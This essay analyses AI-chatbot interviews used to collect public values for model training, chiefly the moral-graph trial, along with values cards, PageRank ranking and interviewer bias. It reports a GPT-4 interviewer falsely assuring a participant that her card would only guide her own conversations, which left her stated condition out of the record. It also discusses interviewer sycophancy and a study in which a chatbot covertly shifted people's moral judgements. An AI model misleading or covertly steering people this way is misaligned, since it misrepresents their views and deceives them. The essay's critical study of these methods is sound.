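The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot replied that she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings. It asked for a personal story, and when she quoted a commandment instead, it asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She then said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself.

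This is the best moment in the interview. Her story contradicted the question's premise that faith had guided her, and nobody could have predicted it from her first message. The next two questions also let her answer in her own way. When the chatbot asked what stood out about that time, she said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. When it asked what she attends to in moments of reflection, she mentioned how others would feel, how scared she had been, and that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions.

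After that the questions became narrower. The chatbot asked whether these considerations opened up new possibilities and helped her find the right path. She replied that they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both, in nearly the chatbot's own words. Someone who relies on the Bible for guidance could hardly have said no, so these answers added little.

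Meanwhile, the chatbot's paraphrases had become broader than what she had said. She wrote about Jesus and the Bible, which the chatbot paraphrased as "religious teachings" and "religious texts". The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", said that ChatGPT should help users of any religion adhere to their beliefs. It listed feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had never mentioned, and left out what she had said about how others would feel. The card may not have been written from her interview, because the system was designed to show participants an existing card if it closely matched their new one.

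She noticed the change. She replied "Yes exactly", but only if the person was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep their faith would violate her own. The chatbot had just asked her for changes and could have limited the card to Christian users. Instead, it told her that the card was specific to her personal values and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. It added that ChatGPT would respect other people's beliefs in their conversations, which was what she objected to. It then asked whether she was now satisfied with the card as it was.

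She said no. The chatbot said that the purpose was to understand how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, and asked whether the card was accurate for those interactions. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript contains no revised card.

The chatbot's reassurance to her was wrong. It had opened by asking her to help decide how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's. Nobody was building her a personal ChatGPT, and her value went into the moral graph, which the team proposed as a shared target for training models. GPT-4 may have improvised the reassurance, since none of the four published strategies calls for it.

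The last two questions both press her, because they change what she is asked to agree to without changing the card. By the end, she only had to accept the card for conversations with herself, a Christian, which she had done from the start. The chatbot got a yes, but her final reply is the same as her first, with the condition still attached.

Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to the things she pays attention to. The first half of the conversation supports them. But her condition disappeared before the other participants could judge whether it was fair, which they were supposed to do in the later stage, when they compared values. Many readers may be glad it disappeared, since a chatbot that served only Christian believers would be unfair to everyone else. Still, an interviewer that removes the unpopular part of an opinion takes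 that decision away from the participants and makes the public look more agreeable than it is.

### Paraphrase, flattery and the interviewer's own views

Models newer than GPT-4 can still get paraphrases wrong. In the conversation reproduced in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the blogger once compared their ideal role to a conductor's. The interviewer then mentioned conductors in six of its messages, though the blogger never used the word again in the interview. This may be good listening, but it could also make a passing comparison look like the main idea of the conversation.

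The interviewer changed the blogger's meaning in a later paraphrase. The blogger described being "lost in a pretty bad mental space" for a few days after a chatbot had encouraged them to dwell on their frustrations. The interviewer called this "losing your sense of self", which is much more alarming, and the blogger didn't correct it. People may leave a paraphrase uncorrected out of politeness, or because they are already thinking about the next question. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only what participants typed, but that doesn't work for an answer like "yes", which has no meaning without the question.

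The interviewer also praised nearly every answer, calling one beautifully articulated and another a profound insight. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, can affect an interview even if the chatbot never states an opinion. Warm praise for one kind of answer encourages people to give more answers like it. Praising every answer equally is less likely to favour one side, but it may discourage people from reconsidering what they just said.

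How much a model flatters people depends on the subject and the version. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* reports that Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's responses on relationships, compared with 9% in other areas. Anthropic says the rate for relationships halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. These figures don't measure how often an interviewer flatters, because they come from people seeking advice and the classifier judged Claude partly on whether it pushed back, which an interviewer usually shouldn't do. But they are a reason to record which version conducted each interview and to avoid changing it halfway through a study.

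The chatbot wouldn't give way to the religious participant, so sycophancy doesn't explain what happened to her. It told her that each individual's beliefs are respected. Most people would probably approve of that principle, but it was the model's own answer to the question it was asking her. The process is somewhat circular, because a developer trains a model to hold certain positions, uses it to ask the public what positions a model should hold, and may then find those same positions in the answers.

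Guven and colleagues point out that human interviewers influence people too, but when a project uses many interviewers, their effects can partly cancel out. Suppose each interviewer shifts the share of people who support some rule by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the shifts are independent and 100 interviewers do equal numbers of interviews, the standard deviation of the average shift is 5/√100, or half a point. A single model is effectively one interviewer, so its shift stays the same whether it talks to 500 people or 80,000. Real interviewers often share a background and training, so their errors won't cancel this neatly, and their advantage over a single model may be smaller.

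People's answers may also be affected when a company's own chatbot asks them about AI. The blogger's session took place in the Claude app, and the chatbot introduced itself as an AI interviewer from Anthropic that was asking about AI. People may hold back criticism in that setting, or they may speak more freely because no person is listening. After its test with professionals, Anthropic acknowledged that knowing an AI system was asking about their use of AI could have changed participants' answers.

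In Anthropic's test, 65% of participants said AI mainly helped them with a task, while 35% said it mainly did the task for them. Claude's conversation records showed a nearly even split. Anthropic suggests several reasons for the gap, including that the two samples differed and that people may not describe their own habits accurately. A human interviewer might have found the same gap, so it can't be attributed to the chatbot.

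For sessions completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine answers with aggregated summaries of Claude usage, and may analyse together what one person said in several studies. This does not cover the December interviews. Linking what people say to how they use Claude could help explain gaps like the one above, but participants who think about it may be more careful about what they tell the company. An independent organisation could use the same interview guide under its own name, with a different model, to see whether people were more critical of Claude.

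### When researchers tell a chatbot to persuade

A chatbot might change what participants believe, as well as what ends up in the record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can be used to change people's moral views. Fifty-three young adults, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had been instructed, without their knowledge, to change their ratings, and four with a second chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

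The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for scenarios where it had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with scenarios where it had argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings after the neutral conversations didn't change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

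According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation, so it is safer to conclude only that the effect lasted. The effect did not reliably extend to how severely people thought the wrongdoer should be punished.

People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nobody talks to them. This chatbot always argued towards the middle, so that drift could look like persuasion. The neutral scenarios began with an average near the middle, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every scenario would be a simpler safeguard.

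Even if the whole effect is real, it shows only that a short conversation can change people's moral judgements when the chatbot has been told to change them. Interview chatbots are usually told not to do this. Their influence might be much smaller, or might push different people in different directions and leave the average unchanged. The neutral chatbot avoided all moral questions, so it doesn't show that an ordinary interview is harmless. Testing that would have required a chatbot that asked people about the moral scenario without trying to persuade them.

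Teng and colleagues also cite research that comes closer to unintended influence, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Like interview participants, these people were trying to express something rather than debate. But the assistants were known to be biased from the start, so this research also shows what a slanted system can do and doesn't establish how slanted an ordinary interviewer is.

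### How to test an interviewer

An organiser can measure an interviewer's influence by randomly assigning participants to different interviewers. Half could talk to one company's model and half to another's, with the same guide, opening question and limit on follow-ups. Or both groups could talk to the same model with different wording, so that one version paraphrases each answer before asking the next question and the other only asks the question. Swapping the order of hopes and concerns would test the problem Anthropic raised about its own interviews. The AInterviewer platform can already randomly assign people to versions with different wording.

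The same model should write the final record in every group, without information about which interviewer the participant had. Otherwise a difference between groups could come from how the records were written. Before looking at the results, the organisers should choose a value, such as the view that ChatGPT should support users in their own faith, and then compare how often it appears in each group. Someone who compares 85 values will find a few differences by chance.

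The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. If the value appears in a share p₁ of records in one group and p₂ in the other, the approximate number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. To detect a difference between 50% and 60%, the formula gives about 385 people per group and a slightly stricter version gives 388, so about 390 would be enough. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% takes nearly 1,600 per group.

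If the moral-graph trial had split its participants into two groups of 250, it could have detected a difference of about 12 or 13 percentage points between them. Splitting Anthropic's 80,508 interviews in half would have made a difference of about one point detectable. A company that already runs interviews on this scale would need only a small fraction of them for a useful test.

If the two groups' records differ, at least one interviewer is affecting them, but the comparison doesn't show which records are closer to what people think. If they don't differ, the two models may well be influencing answers in the same way, since companies train them similarly. A third group could therefore write their own statements without an interviewer. If both models produced more tolerant records than people wrote unaided, the organisers would have found an influence that comparing the models had missed.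 Some of that difference might still come from people thinking harder when they are asked questions, so it would help to show participants their records two weeks later and ask what they would change.

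## Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues use the word "value" more narrowly than most people do. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor, who defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion, for example, intimacy is a value because it is part of what they care about in the friendship, while the restaurant being open is only a condition for having dinner there.

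Much of what people call their values doesn't fit this definition. A word such as "freedom" gives a chatbot little guidance, and "pro-choice" is a position on a policy. In the interviews about the girl considering an abortion, the team found more specific criteria behind such positions. Some participants wanted to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Others wanted to help her find people with more life experience who could give her some perspective. Although a chatbot could hardly endorse both sides' slogans, it could do both of these things in one reply.

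The team contrasts these criteria with the results of Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 Anthropic project in which members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them through Pol.is. The resulting statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that two people who vote for such a statement necessarily share a value.

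All three later joined a larger group that extended the argument. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences leave out reasons. Someone who puts a career before relationships makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others. Written principles can include reasons, but they leave a lot open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which specify what a value has to look like without specifying which values people should hold. They concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

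Their main working example, the values card, is also text that a model has to interpret. A card about helping students learn would narrow the choice in the exam case, but so would a better-written principle. The argument for cards therefore depends on whether the format makes people more specific than they would otherwise be.

### From "honesty" to three cards

The format comes from research on how people search through options. People usually keep or discard options one at a time, based on what they notice about each, and rarely compare them all at once. Klingefjord and colleagues infer that what a person looks for while choosing reveals the criteria behind the choice. They call each thing a person attends to an "attentional policy", which is "constitutive" if the person considers attending to it part of living well. In their final definition, a value is a set of constitutive attentional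 policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

A values card has a title, a one-sentence summary of the value, and then the list of policies. Each policy starts with a noun in capitals, such as "DETAILS" or "OPPORTUNITIES", and then describes what to look for. The team explains that the list matters because people who all say they value honesty may attend to quite different things. The table's last column adds an invented case in which a user asks a chatbot whether her business plan is good.

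| Card | What the person attends to | What a chatbot might do with the business plan |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts about their methods, the limits of what they know, and the line between fact and speculation | Say which of its criticisms rest on evidence and which are guesses |
| Honest Exchange | Precise wording, relevant details, and openings for the other person to share what they know | Explain its criticisms carefully and ask what she knows about her customers |
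| Embodied Authenticity | Bodily sensations that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying, and chances to speak from the heart | Unclear |

The first two cards would lead to noticeably different replies, a difference that the word "honesty" alone would not produce. The third shows a problem with giving people's values to a machine. A person may notice a tightness in the chest when saying something they don't believe, but a chatbot has no body in which to feel it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a human in the same role, for example as a therapist.

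They also claim that attentional policies are never "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid", but some of their own cards don't meet this standard. One parenting card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples of discipline, role models who embody it and strategies for instilling it. Only the last item, the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions, gives a chatbot any information beyond the title.

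Another claimed advantage is that values in this form are harder to fake. People learn what to attend to by living by a value, so a rousing speech shouldn't be enough to make them claim one they have never lived by. But GPT-4 writes the cards, which weakens this argument, because participants only have to recognise a plausible list of things to attend to, and that takes much less experience than producing one.

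### When two cards become one

If 500 people each added a card, many cards would have nearly the same meaning in different words. The team therefore merges duplicates as the interviews go on. It keeps a pool of accepted cards, initially empty. After each interview, the system drafts a new card and, without immediately showing it to the participant, searches the pool for similar ones.

The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The team embeds only the attentional policies and ignores the titles and summaries, so two cards called "Honesty" won't match just because of their names. A language model then judges whether any of the nearby cards expresses the same value. It is supposed to merge two cards only if all of these conditions hold:

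- Someone told to follow one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other.
- The person who expressed one value would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about.
- The cards are about equally detailed.
- Both people would regard any remaining difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to correct both cards in the same way.

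If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and has to say how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise the new card joins the pool.

The participant's check is a useful safeguard, because the model can only predict how somebody would feel about a card. But participants see the existing card without the draft from their own interview, so they can't tell what the merger left out. When asked afterwards, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well. A stricter test would show people both cards, unlabelled, and ask them to choose.

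The order of the interviews also matters, because the first person to express a value supplies the wording that later participants must accept or reject. If the woman who wanted ChatGPT to encourage only Christians in their faith received someone else's card, the model misapplied the second condition, and her objection should have undone the merger.

Merging too few or too many values cards affects the final ranking. If the model leaves two versions of the same value separate, they split the support that one card would have received. If it merges cards too readily, a card can gain support from people who mean different things by it.

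### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues arrange the cards in a moral graph to show which value a model should follow when several apply. The graph is defined as G = (S, C, U, V, E). The scenarios S are situations in which it is unclear how the model should behave, such as the question about abortion. The contexts C are short descriptions, written by a language model, of what makes a scenario morally difficult, for example "When advising someone in distress". U is the set of participating users, V contains their values as merged cards, and the edges E are the arrows between cards. The organisers supply the scenarios and participants, and the process produces the contexts, values and edges.

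An arrow from one value to another means that participants judged the second value wiser in a particular context. The team says a person considers value A wiser than value B if, after learning to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. This can happen because A clarifies what was really important about B, which Taylor calls an "epistemic gain", or because A balances B with something else that matters. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a value that does the latter "more comprehensive". For instance, honesty and tact sometimes conflict, and Edelman and colleagues suggest that respect for the listener could explain when each should come first.

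This definition is attractive because people can agree that somebody has learned something without first agreeing on a general theory of morality. A utilitarian and a Catholic might both think that a father has become wiser if he used to shout at his son and now asks him what is wrong.

### Stories about becoming wiser

The team didn't expect participants to apply this definition to two lists of attentional policies, so it had GPT-4 turn each comparison into a story. The model first groups cards that could plausibly be more or less wise versions of one another. For a pair of cards, it then works out what both values were really about, what someone moving from the old card to the new one would have learned, and how each policy on the old card would change. Finally, it writes a short first-person account of the move.

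In the published example, GPT-4 compares "Inspiring Discipline" with "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "When motivation is an issue". It describes both as ultimately about achievement and personal growth. It also writes a story whose narrator used to push himself to stick to routines and ended up exhausted and uninspired. After a conversation with a friend about astronomy, he spent hours happily researching the subject and realised that he could achieve more through curiosity than by forcing himself.

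Each participant reads three stories, chosen for their similarity to the participant's own value, and sees both values cards for each story. Participants answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in the story became wiser. The team draws an arrow between the cards if a majority says yes. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial described a stricter rule that also required little variation in the answers. The institute dropped 2 of 71 candidate arrows because people disagreed about the direction.

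Each of these majorities comes from a small number of people. Five hundred participants reading three stories each produce 1,500 votes. That averages about 21 votes for each of the 71 candidate pairs, or fewer if other pairs also received votes. If the public were evenly divided over a pair of values, a sample of 21 would quite often produce a 60% majority.

Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish a gain in wisdom from a change of focus. They count the move from discipline to curiosity as a gain because curiosity serves the same underlying good better. But participants judged neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment to be the better value. A parent who moved from one to the other would have decided that something else mattered, so the graph should have no arrow between them.

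The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what GPT-4 names as the shared good. If GPT-4 had said that discipline and curiosity were both about finishing what one starts, discipline could have come out as the wiser value. GPT-4 could also have connected curiosity with family life, since children explore more when they feel secure at home. Another weakness is that the astronomy story concerns an adult with a hobby, while the scenario was about a boy who won't do his homework. One could easily agree that the narrator became wiser and still think that the child needs more discipline.

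The stories also give only one side. The team wrote its prompts to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and it is hard to answer no when the narrator begins exhausted and ends up delighted. Teng and colleagues found that a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements can do so. Even without an argument, the way researchers ask a question can affect the answer. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies, with 719 participants in total, in which the action people judged more moral could change with the method of asking. The studies used dilemmas about sacrificing people, so the effect may differ in size for values cards.

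Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that a convincing story might sway participants, and hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. To test how serious the problem is, the organisers could have GPT-4 write a second story, about somebody who drifted from one enthusiasm to the next until discipline helped her finish something, and randomly assign each participant to one of the two stories. If majorities approved of the change in each story, the votes would reflect the storytelling more than participants' views on discipline and curiosity.

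### How one arrow can beat two

To find the winning values in each context, the team uses PageRank, an algorithm that Larry Page, Sergey Brin and colleagues developed in the 1990s to rank web pages. A page gets a high score if other pages with high scores link to it. In the moral graph, cards take the place of pages and arrows take the place of links. With N values and a damping factor d, the score of a value v is:

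score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ [score(u) / number of arrows leaving u]

The sum covers every value u that has an arrow to v. The first term gives each value the same small share. The second passes on a fraction d of each value's score, divided equally among the values it points to. A value with no outgoing arrows is called a sink, and the part of its score it would have passed on is usually spread evenly over all the values.

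Suppose there are four values, with arrows B→A, C→A and A→D, and d is 0.85. D is the sink. B and C have no incoming arrows, so they receive only their equal share of 0.15/4 and a quarter of what D gives back. They have the same score, b. The others follow from it:

A = b + 0.85 × (b + b) = 2.7b

D = b + 0.85 × 2.7b = 3.295b

The four scores must add up to 1, so 7.995b = 1. This gives about 0.125 each for B and C, 0.338 for A and 0.412 for D. A would win by two to one if the organisers counted incoming arrows, but D wins under PageRank because A passes on most of the support it received from B and C.

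The Meaning Alignment Institute argued for counting support this way in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a post published before the trial. In its example, Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. The institute suggests treating Alice's vote as an endorsement of Betty's judgement on this subject, and therefore as support for Carla's value too. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring for an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question.

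But Alice may admire Betty's value without trusting her judgement of other people's values. The votes for moving from Betty's value to Carla's may not even come from Betty, since anyone who reads the story about that move can vote on it, though the system favours participants with similar values. The institute recognised that counting support this way could make the method less legitimate. It proposed an adjustable limit on how far support passes up a chain, and the most cautious setting counts only direct votes.

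### The case against ordinary voting

Klingefjord and colleagues reject three simpler ways of combining values: averaging them, choosing the most popular, and looking for "bridging" values that appeal to the widest range of people. They have two main reasons. First, values depend on circumstances, and an average loses the difference between what suits a single person in a city and what suits a family of 12. Second, people learn, and an average or a popular vote would give the model the "fat middle of wisdom" when the team wants the values of those who have learned most. The team also rejects markets and bargaining, which broker deals among a limited number of parties. It compares the moral graph to Wikipedia, where many people edit something they share.

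The point about circumstances is true, but an organiser could address it by holding a separate vote for each context. The point about learning is a stronger objection to polling people on their first thoughts than to a vote held after they have heard one another's reasons, as in a citizens' assembly. The moral graph also depends on voting, since each arrow requires a majority vote. It differs from an election mainly in that people compare two values after reading a reason for preferring one of them.

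The moral graph can help a knowledgeable minority. Few people would think of the values of a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, but many might recognise them as wiser than their own after reading about them. An election that counted only first choices would not record that judgment. The method still relies on the majority to recognise expertise, and a good doctor's approach may not sound wise to people who have never been seriously ill.

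Critics of bridging object that statements with broad support are often empty. Klingefjord and colleagues cite as an example a principle from Collective Constitutional AI under which the model should choose the response with the most good qualities. But bridging also prevents a large group from winning on numbers alone, which a bare majority rule does not. If 90% of participants thought a secular value wiser than a religious one, the graph would include an arrow for that judgment even if every religious participant disagreed.

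### Whether the disagreement goes away

The institute believes that disagreement about values is at least partly an illusion that arises when people mistake slogans and rules for values. A participant who says that the girl should talk to her local religious leader may mainly want her to have wise mentors, which many secular participants want too. Klingefjord and colleagues add that some values that seem to conflict actually apply in different contexts, and that both sides can sometimes accept a third value that balances their own. When none of this resolves a conflict, which they say happens about 4% of the time, they draw no arrow between the values and let the model use its discretion.

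This process can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind about what divided them. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one political or social order over another, and give "Abortion is Murder" as an example of a slogan whose underlying value the interview should uncover. But the slogan is also a claim that an act is wrong, which someone can believe without having any view on what the law should be. If the interviewer replaces it with a value about mentors or reflection, the moral disagreement remains but is no longer recorded.

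This may be good enough for many conversations. A chatbot can help a frightened girl find somebody to talk to without deciding whether abortion is wrong. Such a card would be less useful if she asked directly whether abortion is wrong, or where the nearest clinic was, because people who agreed about mentors would probably want different answers to those questions.

The difficulty is greater with what the Meaning Alignment Institute calls "bad values". It does not count white supremacy as a value, so the interviewer should look for a more relatable motive, such as protecting one's community. This makes a model less likely to learn racism from participants. But a white supremacist and the organiser of a neighbourhood food bank could both endorse a card about protecting their community while disagreeing completely about who belongs to it. The graph would then record a shared value, even though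 they agree on little more than the card's wording.

The institute says its method suits questions with an outcome that everyone could accept, and that organisers should not use it to decide which groups win or lose. It designed the interviews and the wording about wisdom to filter out group interests. This can also filter out legitimate complaints, because someone who thinks a rule would harm people like them is asking for protection, even if they can't offer a wiser value.

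### Chains and cycles

PageRank passes support along chains of arrows, so the ranking makes sense only if "wiser" is transitive, meaning that if A is wiser than B and B is wiser than C, then A is wiser than C. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and call for more research, though they think their trial supports it for at least one step.

The assumption would be safe if each new value covered everything important in the old one, just as the largest of three nested boxes contains the smallest. But clarifying a value can mean deciding that part of it didn't matter. A parent might accept a move from discipline to curiosity, and then one from curiosity to letting children set their own goals. The homework becomes a little less important at each step, so the same parent might refuse to go directly from discipline to letting children set their own goals.

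Combining participants' judgments creates another problem. If 60% of participants think A is wiser than B and 60% think D is wiser than A, as few as 20% may think both. Each step in the chain from B to D could therefore have majority support even though 80% of participants reject at least one step.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every individual's ranking is consistent. Suppose one participant ranks discipline first, then curiosity, then family environment. Another ranks curiosity first, then family environment, then discipline, and a third ranks family environment first, then discipline, then curiosity. Two of the three prefer discipline to curiosity, two prefer curiosity to family environment, and two prefer family environment to discipline.

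Some evidence suggests that people are individually consistent and differ from one another, which are the conditions for such a circle. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* found that every human participant's choices fitted uncertain but transitive moral preferences, with extreme differences between people. Participants judged which of two moral violations was worse, so the result may not carry over to judgements about which value is wiser.

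In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to five language models, asking each to compare violations of principles such as care, loyalty and sanctity in 12 sets of choices. Only 36 of the 60 results fitted a single ranking, even by a lenient standard. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking. For three of those four, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. The researchers did not let the models reason before answering, and they did not test GPT-4. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the moral graph, because a consistent ranking in combined data may not be one that any participant holds.

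The institute expected cycles to be rare and to reveal struggles between groups. It thought that if participants stopped asking what was wise and started protecting their own side, their arrows would point in opposite directions. It proposed removing those arrows and settling the question some other way. The trial produced only one small cycle, and the team ignored that cycle's arrows when ranking the values.

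Cycles matter because PageRank produces a winner even when the graph contains one. If someone adds an arrow from D back to B in the earlier example, the scores become about 0.333 for A, 0.320 for D, 0.310 for B and 0.038 for C. The winner changes from D to A, although nobody has reconsidered how those two compare.

A cycle is, however, an unreliable sign of a power struggle. The three parents above produced one without any struggle, and a few careless votes could do the same. A real struggle may also produce no cycle. If one group has 60% of the participants and always votes for its own values, it wins every comparison and the graph looks orderly. The institute particularly wanted to prevent "the numerous" from using the method against minorities, but looking for cycles helps least in this case. The stricter rule that drops contested arrows would help more.

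The scarcity of cycles in the trial is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The final graph had 100 arrows among 85 values, which could form 3,570 pairs, so there were few opportunities for a cycle. Even if every arrow's direction were random, three values all linked to one another would form a cycle only one time in four. GPT-4 also influenced the directions by writing the stories that participants judged. A participant who answers no to a story can help to prevent an arrow, but cannot reverse it unless GPT-4 has also written the opposite story. If GPT-4 consistently wrote stories that moved from rules towards reflection, the graph would have few cycles whatever participants thought.

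### Whether a shared value still guides a model

Moats and Ganguly worry that as values become more universal, they may become less useful for deciding what to do. Republicans and Democrats might both accept that the wisdom of elders is important, but the researchers can't see how this would influence a language model's everyday tasks. Carl Miller, who worked on Recursive Public, told them that values and principles are useful for starting a discussion but poor for developing policy.

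Klingefjord and colleagues have a fairly good answer to the abortion question. They found that the criterion behind respect for authority was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more wisdom and experience. A model following this criterion would ask whether there was an older relative she trusted, which it might not have done otherwise. The graph is meant to apply this card only in certain contexts, since it would be little use to someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

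"Faith-anchored personal growth", the winning card among the religious values in the abortion scenario, gives less guidance. It asks ChatGPT to consider the person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. This would start a conversation, but telling the chatbot that both matter won't help it much in the hard case, where a girl's conscience and church disagree. In the trial, participants found cards from other scenarios as suitable for their own scenario as the cards written for it. The team takes this as a sign that the values generalise, but it could also mean that many of them are too general to suit one situation better than another.

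A related problem arises when more than one context applies to the same message. The girl may be in distress and also have a decision to make, and each context may have a different winning value. The graph ranks values within a context but doesn't rank the contexts themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise constitutions because several principles may apply to one answer with no way of choosing among them, but their own method leaves a similar choice to the model. They expect the context to change during a conversation, so that different values apply at different points, which works better for a long conversation than for a single reply.

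Without training a model, the organisers could test how much guidance a card gives. They would show people the card and two sensible replies to the same request, then ask which reply follows the card more closely. The card would be specific enough to guide a model in that case if nearly everyone chose the same reply, and too vague if they split evenly.

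## What the moral-graph trial found

The Meaning Alignment Institute published its first results on 24 October 2023, four days after OpenAI's deadline for reports. It had recruited the 500 Americans through Prolific, which runs an online survey panel. Each talked to GPT-4 about abortion, homework or the weapons at the 6 January Capitol riot, and then judged three stories. The median participant took 15 minutes. Each session used about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so the whole trial used roughly 17.5 million.

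Klingefjord and colleagues used these sessions to build a graph of 85 values connected by 100 arrows, with one small cycle. About 485 people ended up with a values card, so each value represents fewer than six people on average.

### What participants thought of it

| Result | Share | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% | Interviews that ended with a card |
| Accepted a merged card | 95% | People who felt that an existing card represented them well |
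| Felt represented | 89.1% | People who felt that the process represented them well |
| Thought their value's place fair | 89% | People who saw their card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise |
| Gained respect | 75.2% | People who said they gained respect for other participants |
| Learned about others | 70.3% | People who said they learned something about other participants' values |

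These figures are high for a short task on such divisive subjects. Few participants said in the survey that the chatbot had twisted their words.

Klingefjord and colleagues also had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was. People who opened with slogans felt just as well represented as everyone else. The team offers this as evidence of robustness, meaning that a powerful outsider would struggle to push the results towards its own values. The finding counts against the worry that the interviewer alienates people with strong commitments. But no outsider tried to influence the trial, so it couldn't show how well the method resists such influence. And because nearly nine in ten people said they felt well represented, there was little variation for ideology to explain.

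The 89% for fairness is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. According to the main text, the team showed participants their own value and its two neighbours in the final graph, and asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix refers back to the fairness question, so it probably reports the same answers. Both descriptions remain in the April 2024 revision.

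A participant might think it fair that her value is placed below another, since more people voted for the other, and still want ChatGPT to follow hers, just as voters can accept losing an election and still prefer their own candidate. The neighbouring card that participants saw also wasn't necessarily the winner of that part of the graph. It is safer to say that participants found the placement fair, because that matches the question the team reports asking.

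The team cites this result as support for letting votes pass along chains of arrows, at least for one step. It also argues that if people endorse values wiser than their own, they might be able to check the moral reasoning of an AI system far more capable than they are. Both arguments require that people preferred the other value, not just that they thought their own had a fair place.

The team must also have gone back to participants to ask this question, since the final graph didn't exist until everyone had finished. The paper doesn't report how many replied. Some of those who did had presumably submitted a winning value, which would make it easy for them to agree that its position was fair.

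In its summary of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote that 75% of participants gained substantial respect "for those across the political divide". Further down, the institute describes a survey question about respect for other participants after seeing their values. Values cards don't include the writer's party, so people may have gained respect for participants who wrote thoughtful cards without learning that any of them voted the other way.

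### The comparison with Pol.is

To find out whether these ratings were unusual, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two consultations on Pol.is, each with a separate sample of 300 Americans. One repeated Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, using the same question about rules for a chatbot and the first 25 of the original seed statements. The other asked about the abortion scenario and used the first 25 opening messages from the moral-graph interviews as seeds. Both groups then answered the team's survey questions, and the moral graph scored higher on every question the team compared.

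The paper mentions no random assignment between the methods. It describes separate samples that matched the country on the same traits, but the people who signed up for each could still have differed in other ways. For example, people who like talking to chatbots may have been more interested in one task than the other. Still, sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points between groups of 500 and 300, and the quotas make large differences in age or party unlikely.

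A bigger problem for the comparison is that the groups did different things. Participants in the moral-graph trial chose their scenario, so anyone who disliked discussing abortion could talk about homework instead, but the Pol.is participants had no choice. The abortion group also voted on other people's first messages, the unedited material the interviews were supposed to improve on. The moral-graph participants spent several minutes talking with a chatbot that thanked them and told them their input was valuable.

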